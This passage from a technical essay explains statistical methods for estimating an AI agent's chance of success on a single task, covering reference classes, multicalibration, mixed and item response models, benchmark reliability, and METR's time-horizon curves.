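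Fifty repositories give only a rough value for K. The observed variance has a standard error of about 0.007. Changing the variance by one standard error in either direction changes K to about 12 or about 60, and the estimate for the repository then ranges from 0.42 to 0.54. A fully Bayesian analysis averages over the plausible values of K instead of picking one.

The centre of the prior can matter more than its weight. Partial pooling towards 60% assumes that the repository is exchangeable with the other 49 before anyone looks at its results. If the manager finds that all ten of its tested tasks are long, this assumption fails, and she should pool towards the 20% rate for long tasks instead. With the same weight of 20, the estimate becomes (2 + 4)/30, or 0.20. Task length then explains the poor results without any reference to the repository, and a short task from it should get a credence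 closer to 0.7.

### When two groups disagree

So far one group has always contained the other. Suppose instead that the new task is both short and a performance fix, meaning it has to make a program run faster. The evaluator has published success rates by length and by kind of task, but not by both together. The agent solved 280 of 400 short tasks (70%) and 15 of 50 performance fixes (30%).

Neither group contains the other, so Reichenbach's rule does not determine which one to use. Thorn reports in *Two Problems of Direct Inference* that Reichenbach advised against forming any judgement in such cases. Kyburg and Teng's rule for competing classes would give an interval from 0.3 to 0.7. In *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, Thorn (2019) argues that a reasonable and more informative conclusion is often possible.

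One way to reach a single number is to combine odds. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. They are 1.5 for all tasks, 7/3 for short tasks and 3/7 for performance fixes. By Bayes' theorem, learning that a task is short multiplies the odds by

(share of successes that are short)/(share of failures that are short) = (280/300)/(120/200) = 1.56.

This is the same as 7/3 divided by 1.5. Learning that a task is a performance fix multiplies the odds by 3/7 divided by 1.5, which is 0.29. If both multipliers apply to the new task, the odds become

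1.5 × 1.56 × 0.29 = 0.67,

which corresponds to a probability of 0.40.

Multiplying in this way requires the two features to be independent among the successes and also among the failures. That is, the agent's solved performance fixes must be short as often as its other solved tasks, and its failed ones as often as its other failed tasks. Under this assumption, 14 of the 15 solved performance fixes and 21 of the 35 failed ones would be short, so the agent would have solved 14 of 35 short performance fixes, or 40%.

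The published counts don't show whether this is true. The table gives three possibilities, all of which agree with every published figure.

| What might be true | Short performance fixes solved | Long performance fixes solved | Credence for the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The features are independent among successes and among failures | 14 of 35 | 1 of 15 | 0.40 |
| Performance fixes are hard only because most are long | 7 of 10 | 8 of 40 | 0.70 |
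| All performance fixes are short | 15 of 50 | none tested | 0.30 |

The data also fit more extreme cases. The rate for short performance fixes would be 100% if the 15 solved fixes were all short and the 35 failed ones all long, and zero if the reverse were true. From the data alone, the rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to 100%, and the 0.40 comes partly from the assumption.

Bacchus and colleagues defend independence as a default. Their random-worlds method treats every state of the world that fits the available information as equally probable, so a claim's probability is the share of those states in which it is true. Given the published counts for length and kind of task, this also gives 0.40, because far more states have roughly independent features than strongly related ones. The method is a reasonable way to choose a number when nothing else is known, but the manager usually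 knows something about how the features are related. If she suspects that performance fixes tend to be long, her credence should be above 0.40.

The interval from 0.3 to 0.7 also has a weakness, because it ignores the overall success rate. Suppose tasks with either of two features have a success rate of 30%, against 60% for all tasks. Kyburg and Teng's rule gives exactly 0.3 for a task with both features. But if each feature is a separate reason for the agent to fail, a task with both should be harder than a task with only one, and combining the odds gives a probability of 0.11.

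The best remedy is to ask the evaluator for the missing count. Even 35 tasks would be enough to distinguish 0.40 from 0.70, because the observed rate would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

### Multicalibration

With many features, nobody can count every combination. Twenty yes-or-no features already give more than a million. Multicalibration is a less demanding goal, under which the forecasts need only be right on average in every group on a chosen list, and the groups may overlap. A simple procedure works towards it:

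1. Start with any forecast, such as 0.6 for every task.
2. Look for a group on the list in which the average forecast differs from the share of tasks solved by more than a chosen tolerance.
3. Add that difference to every forecast in the group, and set any result below 0 or above 1 to the nearest limit.
4. Repeat until no group on the list is off by more than the tolerance.

The procedure has to end, because each correction lowers the Brier score by at least the group's share of all tasks multiplied by the squared difference, and the score cannot fall below zero. The table shows the procedure applied to the 500 tasks for the first possibility above, in which 35 of the 50 performance fixes are short. The list of groups is short tasks, long tasks and performance fixes, and the tolerance is one percentage point.

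| Step | Short, other | Short performance fix | Long performance fix | Long, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Correct short and long tasks | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Correct performance fixes | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Correct short and long tasks again | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Correct performance fixes again | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Actual share solved | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

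After the second step, performance fixes have an average forecast of 0.55 but a success rate of 30%, so the next step lowers their forecasts by 0.25. That makes the average forecasts for short and long tasks slightly too low, and the procedure corrects them again. After six corrections, the average forecast for each of the three groups is within a percentage point of its success rate. The forecast for short performance fixes is 0.43, close to the true 0.40, although that combination was not one of the listed groups.

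Full multicalibration also checks each forecast level within each group. For example, among the short tasks with a forecast of 0.43, about 43% should succeed. Given enough data, this check would isolate the short performance fixes and reveal the remaining error of 3 points. With 35 tasks, an error that small could easily be due to chance.

Chance is also the main practical danger. If the list contained all 50 repositories, the procedure would move each one to its own observed rate. As the discussion of partial pooling showed, this is a mistake when each repository has only ten tasks. The list should therefore contain only groups large enough to give reliable rates, and the manager should test the final forecasts on tasks not used to make the corrections.

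### Many forecasts and one task

Two people can place the same task in different groups, each with good statistics, and arrive at different credences. There may be no way to decide between them on one task, but their disagreements can be tested over many forecasts.

Suppose one colleague forecasts success from a task's length and another from the kind of task. They take all the tasks on which their forecasts differ by more than some margin and split them into two sets by whose forecast is higher. Within either set, the two average forecasts differ by more than the margin, so at most one of them can be within half the margin of the actual success rate. At least one forecaster is therefore measurably wrong about that set, and correcting the error improves that forecaster's Brier score. If they repeat this with enough data, their forecasts will nearly agree on nearly all tasks.

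In the example, one colleague forecasts by task length and gives short performance fixes a 0.7 probability of success. The other forecasts by kind of task and gives them 0.3. The agent solved 14 of 35 (40%), so the forecasts were off by 30 and 10 percentage points. On long tasks of other kinds, the forecast by length is 0.20 and the forecast by kind is 0.63. The agent solved 22% of these, so the forecasts were off by 2 and 41 points.

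The reference class problem thus shrinks when people make many forecasts, because two forecasters can't keep disagreeing widely while the data support both equally. But the procedure needs a lot of data. If the two forecasters start with Brier scores of 0.1 and want to agree to within 5 percentage points on 95% of tasks, they need about 34,000 graded tasks to guarantee it, ignoring constant factors. A benchmark of 500 tasks can settle only large and frequent disagreements.

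Agreement also doesn't show that the forecasts match the per-task success probabilities. Two people who can't tell which tasks the split system can solve will both forecast 0.6 for every task and be well calibrated, though p is never 0.6.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, makes a related objection in the debate about fair risk scores. Many authors claim that if a score is calibrated within racial groups, it means the same thing for a member of any of them. Hu replies that each person belongs to many groups. In her example, Emily is a white 20-year-old woman with a risk score of 8, which is supposed to mean an 80% chance of the outcome. Among people with this score, the outcome occurs for 80% of white people and 80% of 20-year-olds, but for 67.5% of women and 70% of white 20-year-old women. The score is calibrated by race and by age, but this does not settle what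 it means for Emily.

Hu grants that multicalibration can make forecasts more accurate, and cites work by Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein that connects it with the reference class problem. But she thinks it makes progress only to the extent that the list contains the right groups. She also argues that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated in every group, because one can always form a group from the cases an imperfect predictor got wrong. This last argument should trouble the manager less, because nobody can identify such a group before seeing the outcomes, and so it offers no better forecast for a new task. Emily's case is a stronger objection, because her sex is known in advance but nobody checked calibration by sex. Likewise, if a developer says its forecasts are calibrated by task length, the manager still doesn't know what 0.7 means for a short performance fix.

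Höltgen draws a different conclusion from the same facts. He argues that every probability comes from a prediction method, made up of a way to describe a situation and a rule that turns the description into a number. When doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, they presumably described her as a woman with a certain genetic mutation and looked up the rate for such women. Höltgen thinks she could rightly treat this as her own risk, provided she understood that it depended on that method. He doesn't think the reference class problem is a real problem, because people can choose a method that they expect to be calibrated on the sets of cases they care about.

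He also shows that if forecasts are calibrated among the cases with the same gains and losses, the total benefit they predict is the total that people actually receive. Suppose each success saves the manager three hours and each failure loses her two, so handing over a task is worthwhile if its probability of success is above 0.4. With a forecast of 0.6 for every task, she hands over all 500 and saves a net 500 hours. With forecasts by length, she hands over only the 400 short ones and saves a net 600. Both sets of forecasts predict their totals correctly, but the forecasts by length lead to a better decision.

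The manager can use this account to choose between methods, but it is less useful for a single important decision. Höltgen accepts that calibration can't be expected on a handful of very serious choices, and suggests that people may sensibly be more cautious there. But he gives a reason to trust a method with a good record. If its average forecast were 20 percentage points too high or too low over a whole population, fewer than 0.4% of the possible samples of 500 cases would show an error below 5 points. This supports the method on new tasks only if there is reason to think the sample is unbiased.

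### The limit on guarantees for individual tasks

The manager might hope for a method that is reliable for every individual task, whatever the population looks like. Statisticians describe this kind of reliability in terms of coverage, which is how often a prediction includes the outcome. For one attempt, a method can predict "success", "failure" or, if it is unsure, "success or failure". It has 95% coverage for a task if its prediction includes the outcome at least 95% of the time.

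Vladimir Vovk proved that no useful method can guarantee this for every task without further assumptions, and Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues later extended his theorem. The theorem applies when tasks are so varied that the same one practically never appears twice. For almost every task, any method with the guarantee must include "success" in its answer at least 95% of the time and "failure" at least 95% of the time. It must therefore answer "success or failure" at least 90% of the time, even for an agent that solves almost everything.

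The reason is that a benchmark cannot rule out exceptions it doesn't contain. For any new task that looks easy, there is a possible population of tasks that matches the real one except on a tiny set of tasks around the new one, where the agent always fails. A benchmark drawn from that population would almost certainly include none of those tasks, so it would look just like the real benchmark. The method would therefore make the same prediction for both populations, and that prediction has to allow for failure if the method's guarantee is to hold for both.

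Estimates of p have the same problem. With one run per task, the even system and the split system produce the same kind of data, so an interval that contains p for 95% of new tasks under either system would usually have to run from 0 to 1.

If the tested and new tasks are exchangeable, guarantees are still possible on average over tasks, and also for groups that the manager names in advance, as long as each group contains enough tested tasks. If the tested tasks are a random sample of each group, the 95% interval for the agent's success rate is about 65% to 75% on short tasks and about 12% to 28% on long ones.

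A method can also guarantee coverage for every group above a certain size, but its predictions become less informative. Suppose the manager wants 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of tasks, including groups she hasn't thought of. All of a method's errors could fall in one group that makes up 10% of tasks, so its overall error rate must be at most 0.5%. Barber and colleagues showed that, without assumptions, no method can do much better than this crude approach. For an agent that fails on 40% of tasks, this approach would nearly always answer "success or failure".

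A more precise estimate of the chance of success on one task requires an assumption about how tasks are related. The manager might assume that the chance of success changes gradually with task length or, as item response models do, that each task has a difficulty that affects all systems similarly. With such an assumption, results on other tasks are evidence about an untested task, and recorded benchmark results can show whether the assumption is roughly true.

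## Recorded results: how success varies between tasks and between runs

The more the success probability p varies between tasks, the further a pass rate can be from p for a single task. Keller and colleagues measured this variation for 22 language models in a February 2026 report for NIST. They used GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (general-knowledge questions in many languages).

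### Two margins of error for one pass rate

A system's accuracy on all similar questions (generalized accuracy) has a wider margin of error than its accuracy on the tested questions alone (benchmark accuracy). Repeated runs remove the uncertainty due to chance in the system's answers, but a different selection of questions could still have been easier or harder.

With n tasks and s runs of each, the squared standard error for generalized accuracy is

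(V + W/s)/n,

where V is the variance of p between tasks and W is the average of p(1 − p), the variance due to chance within a task. For benchmark accuracy, V drops out. The table applies this to the agent that solved 60% of 500 tasks, on the assumption that V and W are equal (r = 0.5 in the earlier notation).

| Runs per task | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
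|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 points | 2.2 points |
| 10 | 0.5 points | 1.6 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.5 points |

Evaluators often calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the results by √n. NIST points out that this gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but an unnecessarily wide one for benchmark accuracy. With one run per task, this method gives a standard error of 2.2 points for both. The manager needs the wider interval anyway, because her new task isn't in the benchmark.

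Counting every run as a new task is a worse mistake. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows the effect with simulated data. It uses 20 tasks, each with p drawn at random between 0 and 1, and simulates 100 runs of each. The first 20 runs of each task gave 400 outcomes, with an average success rate of 48%. With the 20 tasks as the sample, the standard error is 0.073 and the 95% interval is roughly 34% to 63%. If all 400 runs are counted as independent tasks, the standard error falls to 0.025 and the interval narrows to about 43% to 53%.

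More runs make this mistake worse. With all 100 runs of each task, the pooled standard error would be about 0.011, but the correct one would still be about 0.07 because there are only 20 tasks. Even the correct formula assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the population, which Milletarì and Kundu explicitly call a modelling assumption.

### How a mixed model separates tasks from chance

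Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model, a standard method in other fields that AI evaluators seldom use. In its simplest form, it gives each system a capability and each question an effect, and adds the two to obtain the log-odds of success:

log(p/(1 − p)) = capability of the system + effect of the question.

The question effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the data determine its width. A system with a capability of 1.6 has an 83% chance of success on a typical question, 93% on a question with an effect of +1, and 40% on one with an effect of −2.

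The evaluator can use the bell curve to estimate performance on questions outside the benchmark, by averaging over the full range of effects. If the effects have a standard deviation of 2, this system's average over all questions is about 73%. This is 10 points below its chance on a typical question, because hard questions lower the average more than easy ones raise it. Like partial pooling, the curve also keeps the estimate for a question with few results close to the average.

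In NIST's comparison on GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than the simpler methods, with similar central estimates. The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the curve, which an evaluator can partly check against the data. NIST claims the advantage only when the model is well specified. For one new question, the central estimate matters far more than a slightly narrower interval. The estimated spread of the question effects is more useful to the manager, because it indicates how wrong the average could be about her task.

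### Two sets of questions with 83% each

A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, but their results varied in different ways. "Penguins in a Table" has word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether an argument is logically valid. The models' success varied more between questions on the penguin task than on the logic task, but less between repeated runs of the same question.

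For a single system with an 83% pass rate, the variance of one outcome is fixed at 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.14, so more variation between questions means less variation between runs on the same question.

Before any attempt, the credence in success on a new question of either kind should be about 0.83. After the first attempt, the credences differ. If r is 0.6 for the penguin questions and 0.2 for the logic questions (both invented values), the repeated-run formula gives a chance of success after one failure of 33% on a penguin question and 66% on a logic question, so trying again makes much more sense on the logic question.

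### The spread in a real agent's results

Milletarì and Kundu also analysed recorded results from Thinkingbox, a benchmark in which agents use software tools to carry out 507 business tasks in five areas, from hotel-style bookings to banking support. They compared Qwen-3.8-27b, an open language model, before and after further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts.

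Their standard errors are enough for a rough estimate of r. Multiplying the squared standard error by the number of tasks gives the variance of the observed per-task pass rates. A small part of this variance is due to chance, but the correction is minor because each task must have had at least 20 runs for them to estimate success over 20 tries. The table gives the two areas with the lowest and highest values before training.

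| | Banking support | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 104 | 98 |
| Pass rate before training | 47.9% | 64.0% |
| Pass rate after training | 62.4% | 67.9% |
| Approximate r before training | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Approximate r after training | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Tasks with a higher observed rate after training | 69 | 45 |
| Tasks with a lower observed rate after training | 28 | 16 |

This agent lies well between the even system and the split system, and its position depends on the kind of work. Before training, one failure on a task would have reduced the chance of success on the next run from 48% to about 31% in banking and from 64% to about 19% in retail. One success would have raised it to about 66% in banking and 89% in retail. An evaluator advising on retries would therefore have to estimate r separately for each kind of task.

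The comparison of versions also shows that an upgrade can raise the average pass rate without raising the observed rate on every task. The average rose in all five areas, but the observed rate fell on 126 of the 507 tasks and stayed the same on 90. Some of the falls must be due to chance. On 164 tasks, though, the change was large enough for an approximate 95% interval to exclude zero, and only about 25 such cases would be expected if the underlying rates had not changed. These 164 include both rises and falls.

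When Milletarì and Kundu counted a task as solved if at least one of 20 tries succeeded, the two versions scored almost the same. They conclude that training mainly made the agent more consistent on tasks it could already sometimes solve. So if the manager hears that a new version scores 14 points higher in banking support, she shouldn't add 14 points to her credence for every banking task. The increase should probably be much smaller for a task that the old version failed in all 20 runs.

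### Which questions are hard

A mixed model also estimates each question's difficulty, which can be compared with what people knew about the question beforehand, such as its subject. On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found that chemistry questions were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions. This is a reason to put a model's probability of success on a new chemistry question below its overall pass rate.

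The question writers' difficulty labels were much less useful. Questions marked as hard for an undergraduate, hard for a graduate student, or suited to an expert had nearly the same median difficulty for the models. The groups differed mainly in spread, which was widest for the undergraduate questions and narrowest for the expert ones. NIST suggests that people and language models may find different questions difficult, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. In either case, a manager who lowered her credence because an expert had called a question hard would have gained little on this benchmark.

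### The item response model

Psychologists developed item response models to analyse exams, in which many people answer the same questions. An item response model estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the whole table of right and wrong answers. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) describes a common version for AI systems that adds a third quantity, the question's discrimination. If A is the system's ability, D the difficulty and w the discrimination, the probability of success is

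1/(1 + e^(−w(A − D))).

When ability equals difficulty, the probability of success is 50%. Discrimination determines how steeply the probability rises around that point. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes it as how sharply the question separates systems of similar ability.

Suppose an agent with an ability of 0.4 attempts a task with a difficulty of 1.8 and a discrimination of 1. The exponent is −(0.4 − 1.8) = 1.4, and e^1.4 is about 4.06, so the probability of success is 1/5.06, or 0.20. On a task with a difficulty of 0 and the same discrimination, the agent's probability of success is 0.60. If both tasks had a discrimination of 2, the probabilities would be 0.06 and 0.69.

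When all questions have the same discrimination, this is the Rasch model, and the simple form of NIST's mixed model has the same structure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, singles out the Rasch model partly because the total score then contains all the information in the data about a system's ability. Two agents that each solved 300 of the same 500 tasks therefore get the same ability estimate. *Position* (2025), a paper about what AI evaluations assume about capability, points out that when discriminations differ, two systems with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates if their errors fall on questions with different discriminations.

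The model would help the manager most if other systems had already tried her task. Suppose her agent hasn't attempted it, but 30 others have, and those with an ability near 0.4 mostly failed. The probability she gives her agent of succeeding should then be well below 0.6, even though she knows nothing about the task's content. Grouping tasks by length or repository would not give her this evidence of how similar systems do on this task.

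### Where the assumptions fail

The formula requires that stronger systems do better on every question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) checks this on 567 questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, using results from 66 models. For each question, the researchers sorted the models into six groups by their score on all the other questions and plotted each group's success rate. On one question, success rose with overall score, with a correlation of 0.84. On two others, the correlation was near zero or negative, and some models that did well on the rest of the benchmark did worse on them. Such questions may have a wrong answer key or ambiguous wording.

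The formula also requires that, once ability and difficulty are known, success on one question doesn't help predict success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* notes that a language model with no memory of earlier questions can still violate this requirement if two questions both depend on some other factor.

The OpenEval data used for the MMLU check also include results on bAbI, an older set of short reasoning puzzles. One bAbI task gives facts such as "wolves are afraid of mice" and "Emily is a wolf", then asks what Emily is afraid of. A statistical analysis of the models' results sorted the questions into three clusters. One contained all 240 questions with the answer "sheep", and another contained 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf". The models' success evidently depended partly on a tendency to name certain animals. A model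 that answers one "wolf" question correctly is therefore more likely to answer others correctly than its general ability alone would suggest.

A similar analysis of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, found four main dimensions of performance. They looked more like kinds of reasoning than academic subjects, and questions in the same subject could differ greatly. The researchers had GPT-5 suggest a label for each dimension and revised the labels by hand, and they call the result descriptive. Still, it suggests subject headings are a rather crude way to choose a reference class.

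### Too few systems, too many questions

The model is also difficult to estimate because AI benchmarks tend to have thousands of questions and only a few dozen systems, whereas school tests usually have far more students than questions. If 11 of 22 systems solve a question, the observed share of 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points. That figure assumes the systems are independent, which is unlikely when several are versions of one developer's model.

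Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, compared four methods of fitting item response models across 18,000 simulated conditions. They generated the data from three versions of the model, using realistic question difficulties and ability distributions from six benchmarks, so they could check the estimates against the true values. The classical methods could become computationally infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings and estimates for individual questions, particularly when there were few systems or when abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Estimates could be less reliable on real data, where the item response model's own assumptions also fail, because the simulated data satisfied those assumptions.

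Other researchers are more optimistic. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, developed a neural-network method of the same type as one of the four Jiang and colleagues tested. They claim it reliably estimates models' abilities and question characteristics, and they applied it to 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers more than 5,000 safety questions answered by 192 models, and reports that 1–3% of the questions are enough to predict a model's performance on the whole set.

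These successes conflict with the simulations less than they may seem to, because errors in the difficulties of 100 questions can largely cancel when someone adds up the difficulties to predict a total score. The manager needs the estimate for a single question, where errors can't cancel. Jiang and colleagues' doubts about individual questions therefore matter more to her than their doubts about rankings.

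Estimating fewer quantities is a sensible precaution. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) used results in one language to select informative MMLU questions, then tested the selection in another language. The rank correlation was 0.877 with difficulty as the only question characteristic, 0.777 with discrimination added, and 0.729 with a third characteristic. Discrimination seems to be partly specific to each language. Moving from a benchmark to an office is a larger distribution shift than changing the language, so a manager who wants to apply estimates to new conditions has good reason to prefer the simpler model.

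### Scaffolds and the ranking of agents

For an agent, the table of results has a row for each combination of model and scaffold. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that an "ability" estimated from such a row partly reflects the scaffold. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. They analysed 29,923 attempts by 54 models and 13 scaffolds on the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The tasks include web browsing, programming, customer service and reproducing scientific results.

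Their statistical model extends the mixed model above. The log-odds of success are the sum of an overall average, separate effects for the task, the model and the scaffold, and an adjustment for each pairing of these. For example, one adjustment describes how well a particular model works with a particular scaffold. Hardy and colleagues estimated the variance of each component and used the variances to calculate reliability, defined as

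variance of what one wants to compare/(that variance + variance of irrelevant differences).

A value near 1 means a ranking would change little if someone repeated the evaluation with other, similar tasks or scaffolds. What counts as irrelevant depends on the question.

| What someone wants to know | Lowest of the nine benchmarks | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Which combination of model and scaffold is better | 0.935 | 0.994 |
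| Which model is better, whatever the scaffold | 0.148 | 0.841 |
| Whether two scaffolds rank the models alike | 0.151 | 0.852 |

The benchmarks ranked complete systems very reliably, but some ranked the underlying models unreliably. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark with 300 tasks, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the scaffolds.

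A reliability of 0.99 can easily mislead readers about a single task. If a task is equally hard for every system, its difficulty doesn't affect the ranking, so it doesn't count as noise in these calculations. A benchmark can therefore rank two agents almost perfectly while each agent's chance of success ranges from 5% to 95% across its tasks. The manager needs to know this range. Hardy and colleagues also report that the scores were substantially less reliable than the rankings on all nine benchmarks.

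Across the pooled benchmarks, they also put an 84% probability on the claim that changing the scaffold alters which tasks are solved more than changing the model does. A scaffold could affect which tasks an agent solves without making it better overall. If the manager's firm uses a tested model with its own scaffold, the 60% pass rate might happen to carry over, but a list of the tasks the model solved under the old scaffold would be poorer evidence about which tasks it will solve now. An 84% probability is only moderate support, and the data are limited, with just two or three scaffolds per benchmark.

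The leaderboard also contains few repeated runs of the same model and scaffold on the same task. Hardy and colleagues therefore couldn't separate chance from a real three-way effect, in which one model succeeds at one task only with one scaffold. Their results show how success varies between systems and tasks, but not whether a system that failed a task would succeed on a second try. Measuring that requires repeated runs, as in the Thinkingbox data.

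Using several benchmarks was more informative than using more tasks from one. With the same total number of tasks, the projected reliability of the model rankings was 0.44 for a single benchmark and 0.75 for all nine. To check their estimates of the models, Hardy and colleagues compared them with results on four other agent benchmarks. The estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with those results, against 0.46 for a simple average of the nine scores. However, three of the four comparisons included only six or seven models, and the uncertainty intervals for the improvement all reached or crossed zero.

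### Results that evaluators don't publish

All of these analyses need results for each task, but most published evaluations give only totals. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, evaluators rarely share the individual results and routinely discard them after computing the overall score. Some large repositories, including HELM (a collection of standard tests for language models), do share individual results, but their data formats differ.

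The same researchers built OpenEval to show that a common format is possible. It holds more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 questions from 444 models. The number of models per set of questions ranges from 11 to 252. On average, each question has about 67 responses. If 67 models each answered once, their responses are good evidence of which questions are hard, but no evidence of how consistently any one model answers.

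The main objection to publishing such data is contamination: developers may train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, and later success on those questions will then be weaker evidence of success on new ones. The paper replies that developers can filter out known questions more easily, and that evaluators can delay the release or restrict access. A second objection is the extra work. The individual results already exist once an evaluation has run, so most of the work is converting and checking them, although the paper concedes that maintaining a shared archive takes sustained effort.

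Evaluators could avoid much of the contamination problem and still give the manager what she needs by publishing a table of each task's length, repository, kind and result in every run, instead of the text of the 500 tasks. She could use the table to count the short performance fixes directly, estimate how much the repositories differ and calculate r. It would contain little that a developer could train on.

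A score such as 430 out of 500 describes only the 500 tested tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* observes that people read such a score as a statement about a hidden property of the system, which is a stronger claim than a prediction about more questions of the same kind. Hardy and colleagues caution that a benchmark can be reliable without measuring the right thing. An item response model can't place a new task on its difficulty scale until some system has attempted it. Before then, any estimate of the task's difficulty has to come from features that people can observe in advance, and the GPQA labels show that even a question's writer may judge those features badly.

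## Recorded results: success as a function of task length

The observable feature that AI evaluators have studied most is how long a skilled person would need for the task. The manager can estimate this time in advance, and a curve relating it to the probability of success can replace her rough division into short and long tasks. METR, a research non-profit, fits such a curve for each AI system it tests and summarises it as a time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names, a nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a trading program run much faster.

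### Where the human times come from

METR hired professionals with about five years of experience on average, gave them essentially the same instructions as the agents, and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. METR has since enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable timings for 29% of these tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

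The people METR timed were new to each project. When Kwa and colleagues tested agents on issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. If the manager's own engineer could finish a task in 30 minutes, the task length to use when applying these results may be anywhere from 2.5 to 9 hours.

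The timings are also noisy. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of single timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. A manager's guess at a task's length is unlikely to be more accurate.

### The curve and its two horizons

METR assumes that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. If t is the length of the task, the probability of success is

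1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

METR estimates h and β from the system's results. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly that probability declines with task length. The 80% horizon, the length at which the probability is 80%, is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

On the original suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, as METR (2026) records in its release notes for the enlarged suite. METR's figure for the 80% horizon in December 2025 was 27 minutes. Together they give a slope of

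β = ln 4/ln(289/27) = 0.585.

For a two-hour task, (120/289)^0.585 is 0.60, so the probability of success is 1/1.60, or 0.63. For an eight-hour task it is 0.43. Each doubling of length reduces the odds of success by about a third. For the task that takes the manager's engineer 30 minutes, the probability would be 0.79 if the manager used that time, but between 0.41 and 0.59 if she converted it to a contractor's time.

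In a January post on the method's limits, METR (2026) gave a 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. With the same slope, the probability of success on the two-hour task would be 0.49 at the lower end of that interval and 0.80 at the upper end.

Both horizons need to come from the same suite. The enlarged suite raised Opus 4.5's 50% horizon by 11% to 320 minutes and GPT-5's by 55%, but lowered an early GPT-4 version's by 57%. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven systems measured on both suites and found that no single conversion factor fits well. A curve that combined 320 minutes from the new suite with 27 minutes from the old one would therefore describe neither set of results.

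### Tasks shorter than the horizon

A system can fail at tasks shorter than its time horizon, although people often assume it can do them all. According to the curve for Opus 4.5, the system would fail at a two-hour task more than a third of the time, even though the task is less than half as long as the horizon. METR warns that some work is worth handing over only if the success rate is at least 98%.

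A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon does not mean that each task of that length has a 50% chance of success. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives results for GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5's horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. It succeeded in every run on about a third of these tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

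This implies that r, the between-task share of the variance, is roughly 0.7 even among tasks of similar length. A manager with a two-hour task should start with a credence of about 0.5 that GPT-5 will succeed. If the first run fails, she should lower her credence for the next run to about 0.15, and if it succeeds, she should raise it to about 0.85.

Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. If the fitted curves gave the true probability for every task and the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. The curve is therefore a good source for an initial credence, but it predicts the result of a retry poorly.

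### A constant failure rate

A simpler curve needs only one number. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then halves with every additional h minutes of task length:

probability of success = 2^(−t/h).

The essay version, Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, gives a possible reason. A task may consist of a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt, so a longer task offers more chances to fail.

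With a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, this formula puts the 80% horizon at 93 minutes, more than three times METR's estimate of 27. Ord later changed his mind. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. This curve adds a number k to Ord's formula:

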